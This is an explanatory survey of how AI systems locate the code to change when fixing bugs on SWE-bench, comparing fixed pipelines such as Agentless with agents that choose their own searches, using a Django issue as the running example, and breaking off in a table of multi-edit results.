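# Fixed localization pipelines and open-ended agent search in repository bug fixing

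## Finding the code to change

In repository-level bug fixing, an AI system receives an issue (a written bug report, usually filed on GitHub) and a snapshot of the project's code from before the developers fixed the problem. It must return a patch, which lists the lines to delete and the lines to add. Nearly all of the code is unrelated to the bug, so repair starts with localization, which means finding the files, functions and lines that must change to resolve the issue.

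The systems that compete at this task are all built around a language model, but they differ in how much the model controls the search for the code to change. Some follow a fixed series of steps, some let the model decide where to look next, and others let it decide within limits.

The search is hard mainly because a system has to find roughly one line in ten thousand from a couple of paragraphs of prose. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 issues from 12 popular Python projects. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. The developers' fixes edit 1.7 files and 32.8 lines on average, though the typical fix is probably smaller because one edits 5,888 lines.

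### SWE-bench and its two subsets

Jimenez and colleagues built their benchmark from pull requests, which are changes that developers propose merging into a project. They started with about 90,000 and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix, and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass.

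SWE-bench splits each pull request that passed its filters into two parts. Changes to test files become the hidden tests, and the remaining changes become the gold patch, which is the developers' own fix and the reference for where the change belongs. The AI system sees neither. Its patch succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. The resolve rate is the share of issues for which the patch succeeds. The tests don't check whether the system edited the same place as the developers, so localization needs separate measures.

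Running all 2,294 SWE-bench issues is expensive, so most comparisons use a subset. SWE-bench Lite has 300 issues chosen to be self-contained. Each gold patch edits exactly one file, in at most three places, and each issue's text has at least 40 words and no images or outside links.

The Verified subset has 500 issues. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 Python developers screened 1,699 issues from the full set, with three developers reviewing each one. OpenAI removed an issue if any of the three found that its text was badly underspecified or that its hidden tests would reject correct fixes. This filter removed 68.3% of the issues, including one from scikit-learn whose hidden test requires a deprecation warning in an exact wording that the issue text never gives. From the remaining issues, OpenAI included as many as possible of those rated at more than an hour's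 work, then chose the rest at random to reach 500. The annotators judged that 196 of the 500 would take under 15 minutes to fix. Unlike Lite, Verified includes fixes that span files, and *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) counts 71 issues that need changes in two or more. The screening missed some problems, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the set "Flawed".

### A false alarm in Django

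One small issue in Verified concerns Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django includes system checks that inspect a project's configuration for mistakes. In May 2020, Meers reported in *models.E015 is raised when ordering uses lookups that are not transforms* that one of these checks raised a false alarm. In his ordering rule, `supply__product__parent__isnull`, the double underscores step from one database table to the next, and the final `isnull` tests whether the value there is empty. The check stopped with error models.E015 and a message that the ordering "refers to the nonexistent field, related field, or lookup". The same ordering worked when he ran it as a query, so the fault was in the check, not the database code.

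The check walks along such a path piece by piece. If a piece wasn't the name of a field, the old code checked whether it was a transform (an operation that changes a value, such as lower-casing a word) and recorded an error if it wasn't. `isnull` is a lookup, Django's term for a comparison, so the code rejected it even though it is legal. The developers' fix, Django's *Fixed #31538 -- Fixed Meta.ordering validation lookups that are not transforms*, records an error only if the piece is neither a transform nor a lookup. It replaces one line of program code, line 1750, with three, and the rest of the commit is a test and a release note. Tamoyan and colleagues use the same issue as their sample case and show their system identifying lines 1750–1751 of `django/db/models/base.py`, which agrees with the developers' change.

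The benchmark's name for this issue is django-12858, after the number of the pull request.

It is an easy case. The issue contains no file path, but it quotes the error message, which appears in the source code directly below the faulty condition, so a plain text search leads almost directly to the fault. The issue's title also contains a good part of the diagnosis. When Django (2020) first announced the ticket on its mailing list, the title was "Django 3.0 raises invalid models.E015 check error". A maintainer rewrote it after working out the cause, and the benchmark uses the rewritten title, which includes the phrase "lookups that are not transforms".

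### Localization before language models

Researchers were automating this search long before language models could help. One family of methods treats the issue as a search query and the source files as documents. BugLocator, which Zhou, Zhang and Lo published in 2012, ranks files by how closely their text resembles the report and by which files developers changed for similar reports. Later systems also used the code's structure and version history. Another family uses test runs. A line is suspicious if failing tests execute it and passing tests mostly skip it. A variant inserts small artificial faults into the code and records which test results change. Both test-based methods need a failing test, and *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers haven't written one yet when an issue is filed. In django-12858, for example, developers added the test in the same commit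 as the fix.

The new systems still used text matching. Jimenez and colleagues first tried BM25 as a baseline, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. They filled the model's prompt with the best-matching files, up to 27,000 tokens (the units of text that models read and write). For almost half of the issues, the prompt contained none of the files from the gold patch.

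### Who chooses the next step

Every system of this kind has a scaffold, the program around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and control flow. The two designs differ in whether the scaffold's script or the model determines the next search step.

In a fixed pipeline, the designers set the sequence of steps in advance and the model only supplies the answer at each step. On django-12858, such a pipeline might show the model a list of all file names and ask which look suspicious, then show it the function headers in those files and ask again, and finally show it the code of the chosen functions. It would follow the same sequence for every other issue. Agentless, which Xia and colleagues built, works this way.

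An agent is a system in which the model chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. Given the same issue, the model might search for "models.E015", read the matches, open `base.py` near line 1750, and then look up what a transform is. It might also take quite different steps, because nobody specified the order in advance. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no fixed definition of an agent, but their description also centers on each turn depending on the one before.

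Bounded search is a middle option between fixed pipelines and open-ended agent search. The model chooses its own steps within set limits on tools, turns or candidate files. In SHERLOC, the localization system of Tamoyan and colleagues, the model chooses freely among four tools for looking at code but must answer within 20 turns.

Pipelines and agents can use the same model, and both can use retrieval. Xia and colleagues compared Agentless with SWE-agent, which is an agent, using GPT-4o in both. Agentless converts chunks of code and the issue text into vectors, then fetches the files whose chunks lie closest to the issue. Moatless, an agent, also has a retrieval tool, but its model writes the queries and can write another if the first result looks useless. The Agentless script runs a single query, using the issue text unchanged. Vector search is therefore weak evidence of whether a system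 is a pipeline or an agent. So is the amount of thinking the model does, since a pipeline also relies on the model's judgement at nearly every step.

### Keeping score

Evaluating localization requires a way to score partly correct results. For example, a gold patch might edit two files, `models.py` and `forms.py`, while a system returns three, ranked `models.py`, `views.py`, `urls.py`. The system has found one right file, missed one and added two wrong ones.

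| Measure | What it counts on one issue | Score here |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy@1 | whether the top-ranked file is a gold file | 1 |
| recall@1 | share of the gold files that the top-ranked file covers | 1/2 |
| recall | share of the gold files anywhere in the answer | 1/2 |
| precision | share of the answer that is gold | 1/3 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.4 |
| exact match | whether the answer is the gold set and nothing else | 0 |
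| "correct location" | whether the final patch edits every gold file | 0 |

Benchmark scores are averages of such numbers over all issues. The same answer scores anywhere from zero to full marks, depending on the metric. If `views.py` had come first, accuracy@1 and recall@1 would both fall to zero, while the other rows would stay the same.

Accuracy@k extends the first row to the top k files. A paper has to choose whether success requires one gold file or all of them, and readers can easily miss which rule it uses. With k = 3, the example succeeds if one gold file is enough and fails if both are required. Jimenez and colleagues found that BM25 at 27,000 tokens retrieved at least one gold file for 51.27% of issues and all gold files for 39.83%.

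Every Lite issue has a single gold file, so accuracy@1 and recall@1 are equal on that set. They differ on Verified, where 71 issues have several gold files and can each contribute at most half a point to recall@1, so even a perfect ranking scores at most 92.9%. SHERLOC ranks a gold file first on about 88% of Verified issues, but its recall@1 is 81.27%. By a rough estimate, the multi-file issues alone would account for most of that difference. Comparing one system's Lite figure with another's Verified figure would therefore be misleading even if the two sets were equally hard.

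High recall is easy to achieve without precision, since a system could return the whole repository. But irrelevant files made early models, at least, worse at fixing bugs. When Jimenez and colleagues raised the prompt limit for Claude 2, a model from 2023, from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, BM25's average recall rose from 29.58% to 51.06%, but the resolve rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%.

Xia and colleagues use a measure called "correct location", which differs from the others because it is based on the submitted patch rather than the list of files the search returned. A patch counts if it edits all the gold locations, even if it also edits others. A system that finds the right file but edits a different one gets no credit. OpenCSG StarShip, a commercial product, edits the right file on about 90% of Lite issues, far more than any other system in their comparison, but resolves only 23.67%. Xia and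 colleagues couldn't explain the mismatch because the product's code is closed. Its patches may edit many files, which would produce this pattern, but that is a guess.

The unit of code being scored matters as much as the scoring formula. `base.py` is more than 1,750 lines long, so a system that names it for django-12858 gets a perfect file-level score but still has most of the reading to do. For a simple retrieval baseline with Claude 3 Opus, Xia and colleagues report correct locations on 57.0% of Lite issues by file, 30.0% by function and 22.0% by line. Function-level scoring is also complicated by the 26 of 300 Lite issues that have no existing function or class as their target. Tamoyan and colleagues note that several studies leave those issues out. Their alternative scores ranges of lines, regardless of which unit of code contains them.

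All of these measures count the gold patch as the correct answer, but it is only one way to fix the bug. A fault often starts in one place and shows up in another, and a repair at either can give the right behaviour. For django-12858, a patch that removed a trailing lookup such as `isnull` from the path before the check traversed it should also pass the new test, without changing line 1750. Jimenez and colleagues noticed that many gold patches also make structural improvements well beyond what the issue asked for, and a system that leaves that code alone loses recall even though the issue didn't call for those changes.

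In the comparison by Xia and colleagues, the top system, CodeStory Aide, resolved 129 of the 300 Lite issues but covered all the gold lines on only 125 (41.7%). At least four of its patches therefore passed the hidden tests without covering all the lines the developers changed. Some of those may be off by only a line or two, and the true number could be much higher. Xia and colleagues call the measure approximate, which seems right, since it works for large gaps between systems but is weak for small ones.

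The gold patch also leaves out code that a developer had to read but did not edit. Some annotators mark this code separately as gold context, meaning the code they judged necessary to read to fix the issue. Even the three-line Django fix has gold context. It calls a method, `get_lookup`, that does not appear in the old condition, so whoever writes the fix has to learn from elsewhere in the code that the method exists.

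## The case for a fixed sequence of narrowing steps

Designers of fixed pipelines assume that language models are fairly reliable when answering one narrow question about a short piece of text, but much less reliable when they have to plan a long search themselves. The designers therefore plan the search once, use that plan for every issue, and leave the model a few reading tasks.

The clearest example is Agentless, which Xia and colleagues tested with GPT-4o in 2024. It resolved more SWE-bench Lite issues than any open-source agent at the time, though eight closed-source systems resolved more.

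The Django bug from the previous section, django-12858, illustrates what the model can see at each step. The Django passages below are worked out from the published method, not taken from a real run.

### Choosing the files

Agentless first narrows the repository to a few files without giving the model any code. A script writes out an indented list of folders and files, much like the output of the Linux command `tree`, and puts it in a prompt with the issue. The model returns the most suspicious files in ranked order, and Xia and colleagues kept the top three.

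For django-12858, the model would read about an `ordering` rule that triggers error models.E015, then look for promising file names. `django/db/models/base.py` is a reasonable guess because the issue concerns models, but so are `django/core/checks/model_checks.py`, because the false alarm came from a system check, and `django/db/models/lookups.py`, because the title mentions lookups. The string "E015" appears in `base.py` right beside the fault, but a list of file names doesn't show that.

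A second route, the vector search mentioned earlier, does use the code. Agentless first shows the model the same file tree and asks which folders are irrelevant. It discards those folders and cuts the remaining files into chunks of 512 tokens. An embedding model from OpenAI supplies the vectors, and Agentless compares the issue's vector *a* with each chunk's vector *b* by cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

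The value is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, which should mean the texts are about similar things. The files containing the closest chunks form a second list.

This route suits the Django bug because the issue quotes the error message and one chunk of `base.py` contains most of it. That chunk should score well even though the rest of the file is about other things. However, Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that converting a rare identifier into a vector can lose the rarity that made it useful. Agentless also can't look up an exact string such as "E015", which is probably the first thing a developer would do here. Meers wrote in his report that he thought the ordering had worked until the change in ticket 29408. A developer could open that ticket, but the script has no step for doing so.

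Agentless then combines the two lists, favouring files that appear in both, and passes the result on.

### From files to lines

Three files can run to several thousand lines. Agentless reduces each file to a skeleton that keeps class and function headers, class fields, and class-level or module-level comments, but omits function bodies. It then puts all the skeletons into one prompt, and the model lists the classes and functions to examine to fix the issue, with no limit on the number.

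The skeleton of `base.py` omits everything that made the Django issue easy to search for, including "E015" and the error message, as well as the faulty condition. It keeps a long list of headers, one of which is `_check_ordering`. The model would probably pick that function because its name nearly summarizes the complaint. If Django's developers had called it `_validate_options`, the same prompt would have given the model a much weaker clue.

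The next prompt is the first to include function bodies. In it, Agentless supplies the full code of everything the model picked and requests the final edit locations, which can be line numbers, functions or classes. For django-12858, this code would include the condition that Django's developers changed, `fld.get_transform(part) is None`, just above the E015 message.

Agentless samples four answers to this last question. It raises the temperature, which makes the model's output more random, so the answers can differ. One might contain only the faulty line and another the whole of `_check_ordering`. The earlier steps run only once, with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most likely token.

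The model writes ten patches for each of the four sets of locations, and Agentless chooses among the forty using the project's existing tests, a test the model wrote to reproduce the bug, and a majority vote. Agentless resolved 96 SWE-bench Lite issues when it repaired from the four sets separately and 85 when it merged them into one.

The model that writes the patches is given the chosen locations plus ten lines of code on either side. For the Django bug, that window would contain the faulty condition but might not contain `get_lookup`, the method that the correct fix calls. The function-selection step selects code worth examining, so it could include `get_lookup`. The last step selects places to edit, so it would probably leave out `get_lookup`, which doesn't need editing. GPT-4o may be able to supply the Django method from memory, but on a private codebase it would have to guess.

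The pipeline is designed to target the gold patch and finds the gold context only by chance. The usual localization scores don't measure this drawback of narrowing.

### What each step loses

Because Agentless always takes the same steps, Xia and colleagues could count, after each step, how many of the 300 Lite issues still had their gold location in the retained code. These results are for GPT-4o in 2024, and their absolute levels are out of date. The table gives the percentages as numbers of issues.

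| After choosing | Issues with the gold location still included | Issues lost at this step | Average lines kept | Cost of the step per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| files | 245 (81.67%) | 55 | 3,424 | $0.06 |
| classes and functions | 175 (58.33%) | 70 | 698 | $0.02 |
| edit locations (one greedy answer) | 152 (50.67%) | 23 | 189 | $0.06 |

The file step keeps 81.7% of all issues, the function step keeps 71.4% of those, and the line step keeps 86.9% of what is left, so 50.7% remain after all three steps. Each of the four sampled answers that Agentless uses by default does about as well, keeping 48.33% to 49.67% of issues with 165 to 213 lines.

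The function step loses the most issues, which is surprising because it cuts the code only by a factor of five. The file step cuts it by a factor of more than a hundred, if Lite projects are about as large as the SWE-bench average.

Some of that loss may come from the 26 Lite issues that have no existing function or class to find. Even if all 26 were lost at this step, 44 losses would remain unexplained.

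GPT-4o was less likely, on average, to pick the right function when Xia and colleagues gave it complete files instead of skeletons. The gold location survived in 53.67% of issues (161) with complete files, compared with 58.33% (175) with skeletons, and the step cost $0.15 rather than $0.02. This happened even though complete files let the model see the code that would settle the question, including every error code and message in `base.py`.

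Their explanation is that models handle long prompts badly and lose track of what matters. This fits the earlier results with Claude 2, and the skeleton depends on this assumption more than any other. If a model can read 3,424 lines without getting confused, hiding the function bodies only removes information, and the remaining reason to do it is the lower price.

Skipping the function step and asking for edit locations directly from the chosen files kept the gold location in 47.00% of issues at a cost of $0.18. The normal sequence kept it in 50.67% and cost $0.08, counting $0.02 for choosing functions and $0.06 for the final step. Jarmak concludes that the number of steps is a poor guide to cost, since removing one increases the work in the step that remains.

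The accuracy difference in that test is only 11 issues out of 300. The four sampled answers to the same question kept the gold location in 149, 148, 148 and 145 issues, so chance variation between runs seems to be a few issues. Another set of 300 bugs could shift the gap further. The accuracy result suggests that the extra step does no harm and probably helps a little. The saving is much more certain because it follows from the length of the prompts.

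The file step had its own tests:

| How Agentless chose the files | Issues with the gold file included | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| model reads file names only | 236 (78.67%) | $0.02 |
| embeddings, all folders | 203 (67.67%) | $0.05 |
| embeddings, irrelevant folders removed | 211 (70.33%) | $0.04 |
| both lists combined | 245 (81.67%) | $0.06 |

Removing folders helps a little and saves money because there is less code to embed. The most striking result is in the first row, where a model that sees no code finds the right file more often than a search through the code itself. Adding that search to the model finds the right file for only nine more issues.

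File names were also useful in later work. In *Retrieval-Oriented Code Representations in Agentic Bug Localization*, Caumartin, Chen and Costa (2026) gave Qwen2.5-coder 32B, an open model, only the issue and the file paths. It placed a gold file among its top five for 66.8% of Verified issues. BM25, the word-matching formula, reached 67.6% with the complete source code but only 28.4% with the paths alone. So the model got far more out of the paths than word matching did. It may have reasoned from the names or remembered where things are in these well-known projects.

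### Why the designers distrusted agents

Xia and colleagues give three reasons for not letting the model plan the search, and the reasons have aged differently.

The first argument for a fixed sequence is that the model doesn't have to operate tools. An agent must write requests in a format its tools can interpret, and someone has to design those formats carefully. A clumsy tool or a malformed request wastes a call to the model and can also mislead the agent, because its next decision depends on the result. In Agentless, the script runs all the searches, and the model only has to return a list of files, functions or lines. This argument applies to the tools and models of 2024, and it weakens as either improves.

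Another objection to agents is the lack of control. An agent chooses from a large set of possible actions, often with few checks on whether a choice makes sense, and may take 30 or 40 turns. When it searches the wrong part of the code, someone has to read through those turns to find the bad decision. Agentless leaves a much shorter record to check. For example, if `base.py` is on the file list but `_check_ordering` is missing from the function list, the function step failed.

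This is probably their best argument, since it doesn't depend on how capable the model is. The stage table is an example. Making the same table for an agent would require first deciding which of its turns count as choosing files and which as choosing functions. A fixed script also makes it easier to compare models, because the search procedure stays the same when the model changes. That may be part of why OpenAI used Agentless to present the coding results of GPT-4o and o1, although Xia and colleagues attribute the choice to Agentless's performance.

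The remaining argument is that models are poor at correcting their own mistakes. They tend to rely on whatever a tool returns, even if it is irrelevant or misleading, so one wrong step can affect every later step.

As a rough calculation, suppose an agent makes a good decision 98% of the time and never recovers from a bad one. After 30 turns, it would still be on track with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Agentless reaches 51% with three steps that are each far less reliable. Under these assumptions, long searches look like a bad idea because even a very reliable agent loses most of its advantage over that many turns.

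But the calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that an agent never recovers from a mistake. If an agent opens the wrong file, sees that it is irrelevant and opens another, it has lost only a few cents. The pipeline cannot go back, so it is the design in which errors accumulate in this way. Weak self-correction favours pipelines only if it is so weak that being able to go back helps less than the extra opportunities for error hurt.

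Xia and colleagues base this last point on earlier studies of self-correction. Their own experiments compare whole systems, and Agentless differs from the agents in its patch sampling and test-based selection as well as in its search. Its good results therefore show that a system can work well without an agent, but they don't establish that any of the three weaknesses held the agents back.

### A missed file stays missed

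A pipeline with a fixed order cannot undo its early mistakes. Jarmak notes that if the model picks a bad edit location, the patch may fail its tests, which at least shows that something went wrong, but if the file step leaves out the right file, every later step works without it, however capable the model is. The recall of the file step therefore limits the whole pipeline, and for Agentless on Lite that limit was 81.67%.

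Suppose the file step had returned `model_checks.py`, `lookups.py` and `options.py` for django-12858. The next prompt would contain three skeletons, none with a `_check_ordering` in it, and the model would have to choose which functions to examine. A developer would soon go back to the file list, but the method as Xia and colleagues describe it has no branch for "none of these". The model would pick something anyway, the last step would find lines to edit in it, and Agentless would produce forty patches in the wrong files.

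The same applies to functions. The 70 issues lost when the model reads the skeletons are as unrecoverable as the 55 whose files are missing. Better file selection would raise the upper limit but wouldn't recover those 70.

Defenders of pipelines have several replies, and they cover different parts of the problem.

Sampling is effective, but Agentless samples only at the last step, when it selects lines. Merging several sampled answers there keeps the gold location in 169 of the 175 issues where it survived the earlier steps, or 56.33% of all issues, though the merged set is also longer, at 342 lines. Sampling at this step cannot recover a file or function that an earlier step removed. A designer could sample the earlier steps too. Asking for suspicious file names costs only two cents per issue, so asking four times would be affordable. Xia and colleagues don't report trying this, and it is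 hard to say how much it would help, because the four answers might all miss the same files.

Merging the list from a model that reads file names with the list from a search over code helps with missing files, because the two methods make different mistakes and one can find files that the other misses. In Agentless, the merged list covered nine more issues than names alone. A longer list also helps, but it adds code to every later prompt, and the pipeline was designed to avoid long prompts.

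Jarmak suggests inspecting what passes from one step to the next. The file step would record why it kept each file, which files it rejected and which choices were uncertain. A check could then compare the list of kept files with the files that the chosen code imports, or with the results of a second search, and widen the list before the next step. All of this fits in a script. However, this is engineering advice without a measured gain to support it, and each added check makes the pipeline slightly more complex.

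Jarmak also concedes that the approach suits some tasks better than others. Fixing a reported bug usually splits into finding the code to change and changing it. In exploratory refactoring, where programmers reorganize code without knowing in advance how far the changes will reach, the relevant files may become clear only after editing has begun. A pipeline that cannot return to an earlier step would keep refining its answer within the wrong files.

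### Better retrieval for the early steps

If the early steps limit everything else, the natural response is to improve those steps and leave the control flow fixed. Later designs have done this by training models for the search or changing what the model reads.

SWERank, which Reddy, Suresh and colleagues published in 2025, trains an embedding model on real issues paired with the functions that developers changed to fix them. A general embedding model places similar texts close together, but a bug report often isn't similar to the faulty function, because it describes a symptom that the code may never mention. SWERank's training pulls each issue towards the functions that were changed and pushes it away from functions that look relevant but needed no change. At search time, the system retrieves the functions closest to the issue. A second trained model then reads the issue together with those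 candidates and reranks them.

This is still a fixed pipeline, in which the same two steps run for every issue. But it has no file step, so it avoids the risk of discarding a file because of an uninformative name. For django-12858, the body of `_check_ordering`, including the error message, would be ranked directly against other functions. The hard cutoff is now at the shortlist, so if retrieval doesn't return the right function, the second model can't promote it.

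Chang and colleagues (2025) kept the original levels and trained separate models to find files, functions and statements. Jarmak cites their results as tentative support for handling each level as its own problem. Jarmak also reports that RepoGraph, an add-on that records where each piece of code is defined and used, produced gains in both pipelines and agents. Some improvements to retrieval therefore don't favour either design. A link of the kind RepoGraph records would lead from the Django check to `get_lookup`.

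Caumartin and colleagues tested how the model's input affects its results, and finished by modifying the file stage of Agentless. They had a language model, GPT-OSS 20B, read every source file and write a short summary of its main classes and methods and its role in the project. File names give very little information and the full code is too long, so the summaries are a compromise. The summary of `base.py`, for example, might mention that the file checks the options developers set on their models, which is the clue missing from its name. The summaries for the Verified projects total 39.7 million tokens, about a twentieth of the 830 million in the source code.

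Qwen2.5-coder 32B put a gold file in its top five for 73.6% of Verified issues when it searched the summaries, up from 66.8% with file paths. Combining the two lists gave 80.2%. Smaller models did worse with summaries than with paths. The 14B version, for example, fell from 51.2% with paths to 44.0% with summaries.

Another kind of summary worked poorly. Caumartin and colleagues had the model invent five plausible bug reports for each file, hoping the real report would resemble one of them. BM25 search over these invented reports put a gold file in the top five for only 9.4% of Verified issues.

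To modify Agentless, they added a third file list, drawn from the role summaries, to its existing two. They merged the lists by reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a file a score of 1/(*c* + *r*) for each list it appears in, where *r* is its rank there and *c* is a constant, and adds up the scores. With *c* set to 60, for example, a file that comes first in one list and appears in no other scores 1/61, or about 0.016. A file that comes fourth in two lists scores 2/64, or about 0.031, so it ranks higher. The formula favors files that appear in several lists, and because it uses only ranks, it can combine lists from methods whose scores aren't comparable.

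In a final step, the model reordered up to 18 candidates based on their role summaries. Summaries are useful here because the candidates have to fit in one prompt. A related test used up to 20 candidates and a limit of 16,000 tokens. With source code, five files or fewer fit in the prompt for more than 80% of Verified issues, and reordering made the lists slightly worse. With summaries, all 20 typically fit, and reordering improved the lists.

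Hit@6 is the share of issues with at least one gold file among the first six. With Qwen2.5-coder 32B on Verified, the original file stage scored 0.898. Adding the role summaries raised this to 0.918, and reordering raised it to 0.940. Caumartin and colleagues describe the total gain as 4.7%, which is relative to the starting score. The gain is 4.2 percentage points, or 21 of the 500 issues. The number of issues with no gold file in the list, an error the pipeline can't undo, fell by about 40%, from 51 to 30.

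These scores aren't comparable with the 81.67% that Xia and colleagues measured, because the benchmark subset, the model and the length of the list all differ. Hit@6 is also a lenient measure for issues that need changes in several files. Someone has to update the summaries as the code changes, and the study doesn't account for that work.

The experiment stopped at the file list, before the steps that select functions and lines and write patches. It therefore doesn't show how many of the 21 extra issues would get through the skeleton step, where GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of the issues that reached it.

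## The case for letting the model choose its own searches

An agent that opens the wrong file can search again, which a fixed pipeline can't do. Most of the case for agents follows from this difference. How much it helps depends on how well models use that freedom, which researchers have studied in thousands of recorded agent runs.

### The agent loop

An agent's scaffold works in a loop. It sends the model the issue and a record of everything done so far, and the model replies with a command. The scaffold runs the command in a copy of the repository, then adds the command and its output to the record. The loop ends when the model submits its answer or hits a limit on turns, time or money.

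In symbols, let *q* be the issue, *a*ₜ the command at turn *t* and *o*ₜ its output. The model chooses *a*ₜ after reading

*q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ₋₁

The agent's first search depends only on the issue and the scaffold's instructions, while its tenth can depend on the outputs of the previous nine. Chance also affects what the agent does next. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) restarted an agent several times from identical records at each of ten points, and its next action varied at five of them.

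A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the whole record goes into every prompt and the bill grows with each turn.

### Special commands or a plain shell

Designers still have to decide which commands the model can use. SWE-agent, which some of the creators of SWE-bench built in 2024, has commands made for a language model, including one that finds files by name and others that search for a string in a file or folder. When a search has too many hits, the tool returns a message saying to narrow the query instead of filling the model's context with results. Opening a file shows about 100 lines at a time, and the model can scroll or jump to a line number.

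SWE-agent's window, like Agentless's file skeletons, is meant to limit how much the model has to read. But the window shows real code, and the model chooses which part to view.

The same group's later mini-SWE-agent drops the special commands and gives the model only a Unix shell. The model searches text with `grep`, lists files with `find` and prints a range of lines with `sed`. This works only if the model already knows the shell well. Using existing shell commands also weakens one of the objections that Xia and colleagues raised in 2024, that someone has to design an agent's tool formats carefully.

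### An agent on the Django bug

The search below is an illustration, not a recorded run.

The issue behind django-12858 includes an error code, so a sensible first command is `grep -rn "E015" django/`. Other checks may share the number, but searching for the full code, `models.E015`, leads directly to `django/db/models/base.py`.

The agent then prints the lines around the match and sees the faulty condition, `fld.get_transform(part) is None`. Searching for the definition of `get_transform` to learn what it does leads to a class that also defines `get_lookup`. The developers' fix calls `get_lookup`, which Agentless's narrow final window might not include.

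Next the agent could write a script that defines a small Django model with Meers's ordering rule and runs Django's checks on it, which should reproduce the false alarm. After changing the condition, it could rerun the script to see whether the alarm is gone. Because Meers mentions ticket 29408, the agent could also search the project's version history for that number and read the change that introduced the check.

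The quoted error code makes this search easy. If Meers had written only that Django rejected his ordering, the model would have had to start from a word like "ordering", which matches a lot of code in a web framework.

### What the model gains by choosing

An agent's ability to recover from a bad decision matters most, because it answers the main argument for pipelines. Long searches looked bad in the previous section's rough calculation only because of the assumption that an agent never recovers.

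He and colleagues have some evidence on that assumption. They ran Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, with GPT-5.5 on 499 Verified issues and asked it only to find the files to change. They then replayed runs on 38 of those issues from 190 points, about 1,900 replays in all, to estimate how much each stretch of a run changed the final answer. After correcting for the number of tests, they could not statistically distinguish any of the 190 effects from zero. The issue itself mattered far more, explaining 64% of the variation between replays that remained after an adjustment for average success, against about 20% expected by chance.

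If one bad decision usually caused a run to fail, some of those effects should have been large. But eight replays per point is a small sample, and in half of the stretches every replay ended the same way. He and colleagues treat the result as a limit on what they could measure. The result is consistent with the idea that agents recover from most bad decisions, but it doesn't establish it.

A second advantage is that each output can suggest the next query. When the agent in this study moved to something it had not visited before, the target had appeared in earlier output 68.9% of the time. When He and colleagues tried to predict these moves from the latest output alone, the right target was among the top three guesses 32.6% of the time. The figure was only 5.8% when they used the dependency graph, a map of which files use which others. So the agent seems to work mainly from leads it has just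 seen, much as the Django search moves from an error code to a condition and then to a method.

The remaining 31% of new targets had not appeared in any output. The model may have taken them from the issue text, guessed them from naming conventions or remembered them from training.

Agents can also run code during their search. Issues usually come without a failing test, but an agent can write one and follow the stack trace, the list of function calls that led to the error. Agentless uses its own test only after the search is over.

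Finally, when the model chooses its own searches, nobody has to predict them in advance. New free-text searches made up 21.6% of the agent's steps in the study by He and colleagues, and their predictor had the right query among its top three guesses only 2.9% of the time. Someone writing a script in advance would face the same difficulty with less information. The number of steps also varies a lot between runs. Three runs they describe in detail took 8, 16 and 29 steps, and a script that suits the first would probably end too early for the third.

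### Fifty files seen, six or seven opened

An agent that chooses its own searches can find its way through a repository while reading only a few files. In a study by He and colleagues, about 50.5 different files came up in an average run, and the agent visited 6.5 of them. An average SWE-bench project has around 3,000 files, so the agent's own searches did most of the narrowing that a pipeline does in its file-selection step.

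The agent's final list included every gold file on 93.99% of issues. The figure was lowest for the documentation tool Sphinx, at 88.6% of 44 issues, and reached 100% on the 32 scikit-learn issues. The agent could add extra files without penalty, so this measures recall, not precision. The result also comes from a strong model on well-known public projects, and a model that had seen those projects in training would need to search less.

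### Why some builders dropped the index

Companies that sell coding agents have had to make the same choice, and some have explained it. The alternative they usually discuss is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches relevant text from a prebuilt index and puts it in the prompt. For code, the index is often a vector database like the one Agentless uses.

Anthropic's Claude Code started with such a database. The software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, summarizing an interview with the agent's creator, Boris Cherny, describes Claude Code's current search as "just glob and grep", meaning matching file names by pattern and matching text inside files. The team had also tried having models build an index recursively. The newsletter reports that live search outperformed RAG and that the alternatives had drawbacks such as stale indexes and complicated permissions.

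Cline, which makes another coding agent, takes the same position in *Why Cline Doesn't Index Your Codebase* and calls it a "fundamental design decision", citing code quality and security. In jxnl.co's *why i stopped using rag for coding agents and you should too* (2025), Nik, who works at Cline, says he had long relied on RAG but is now "actively anti-RAG" for any coding agent company.

A search index is a copy of the code at one moment, which creates two practical problems. An agent edits files as it works, so the index goes out of date during the task unless something keeps rebuilding it, while `grep` reads the current files. The index also has to be stored somewhere, and a company may not want a second copy of its private code on another server. These problems remain even if vector search finds the right file as often as `grep` does.

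The claim about quality is harder to assess because these statements come from people with a product to defend and include no published measurements. AI Engineer (2026) summarizes a conference talk that argues for adding an index to Claude Code. The speaker, Kuba Rogut, is from turbopuffer, which also has a product to defend, a search database. The write-up accepts Cherny's account but points out that one agent's experience doesn't make vector search unsuitable for every other agent. It also notes that many requests don't need an index, so a test that averages over all requests can hide a real benefit on the few that do.

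These builders also let the model write the queries and react to the results, and their experience suggests that this can replace much retrieval machinery.

### Bugs that need several edits

Bugs whose fixes change code in more than one place should suit agents, because finding the first place can lead to the second. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial agents on 404 such bugs, 372 from Java projects and 32 from Python projects in Verified. Each developer fix changes at least two separate blocks of code, though in 266 cases all the blocks are in one file.

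| Agent | Model | Patch changes every file the developers changed | Patch passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5 | 304 (75.3%) | 353 (87.4%) |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 267 (66.1%) | 375 (92.8%) |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 199 (49.3%) | 174 (43.1%) |
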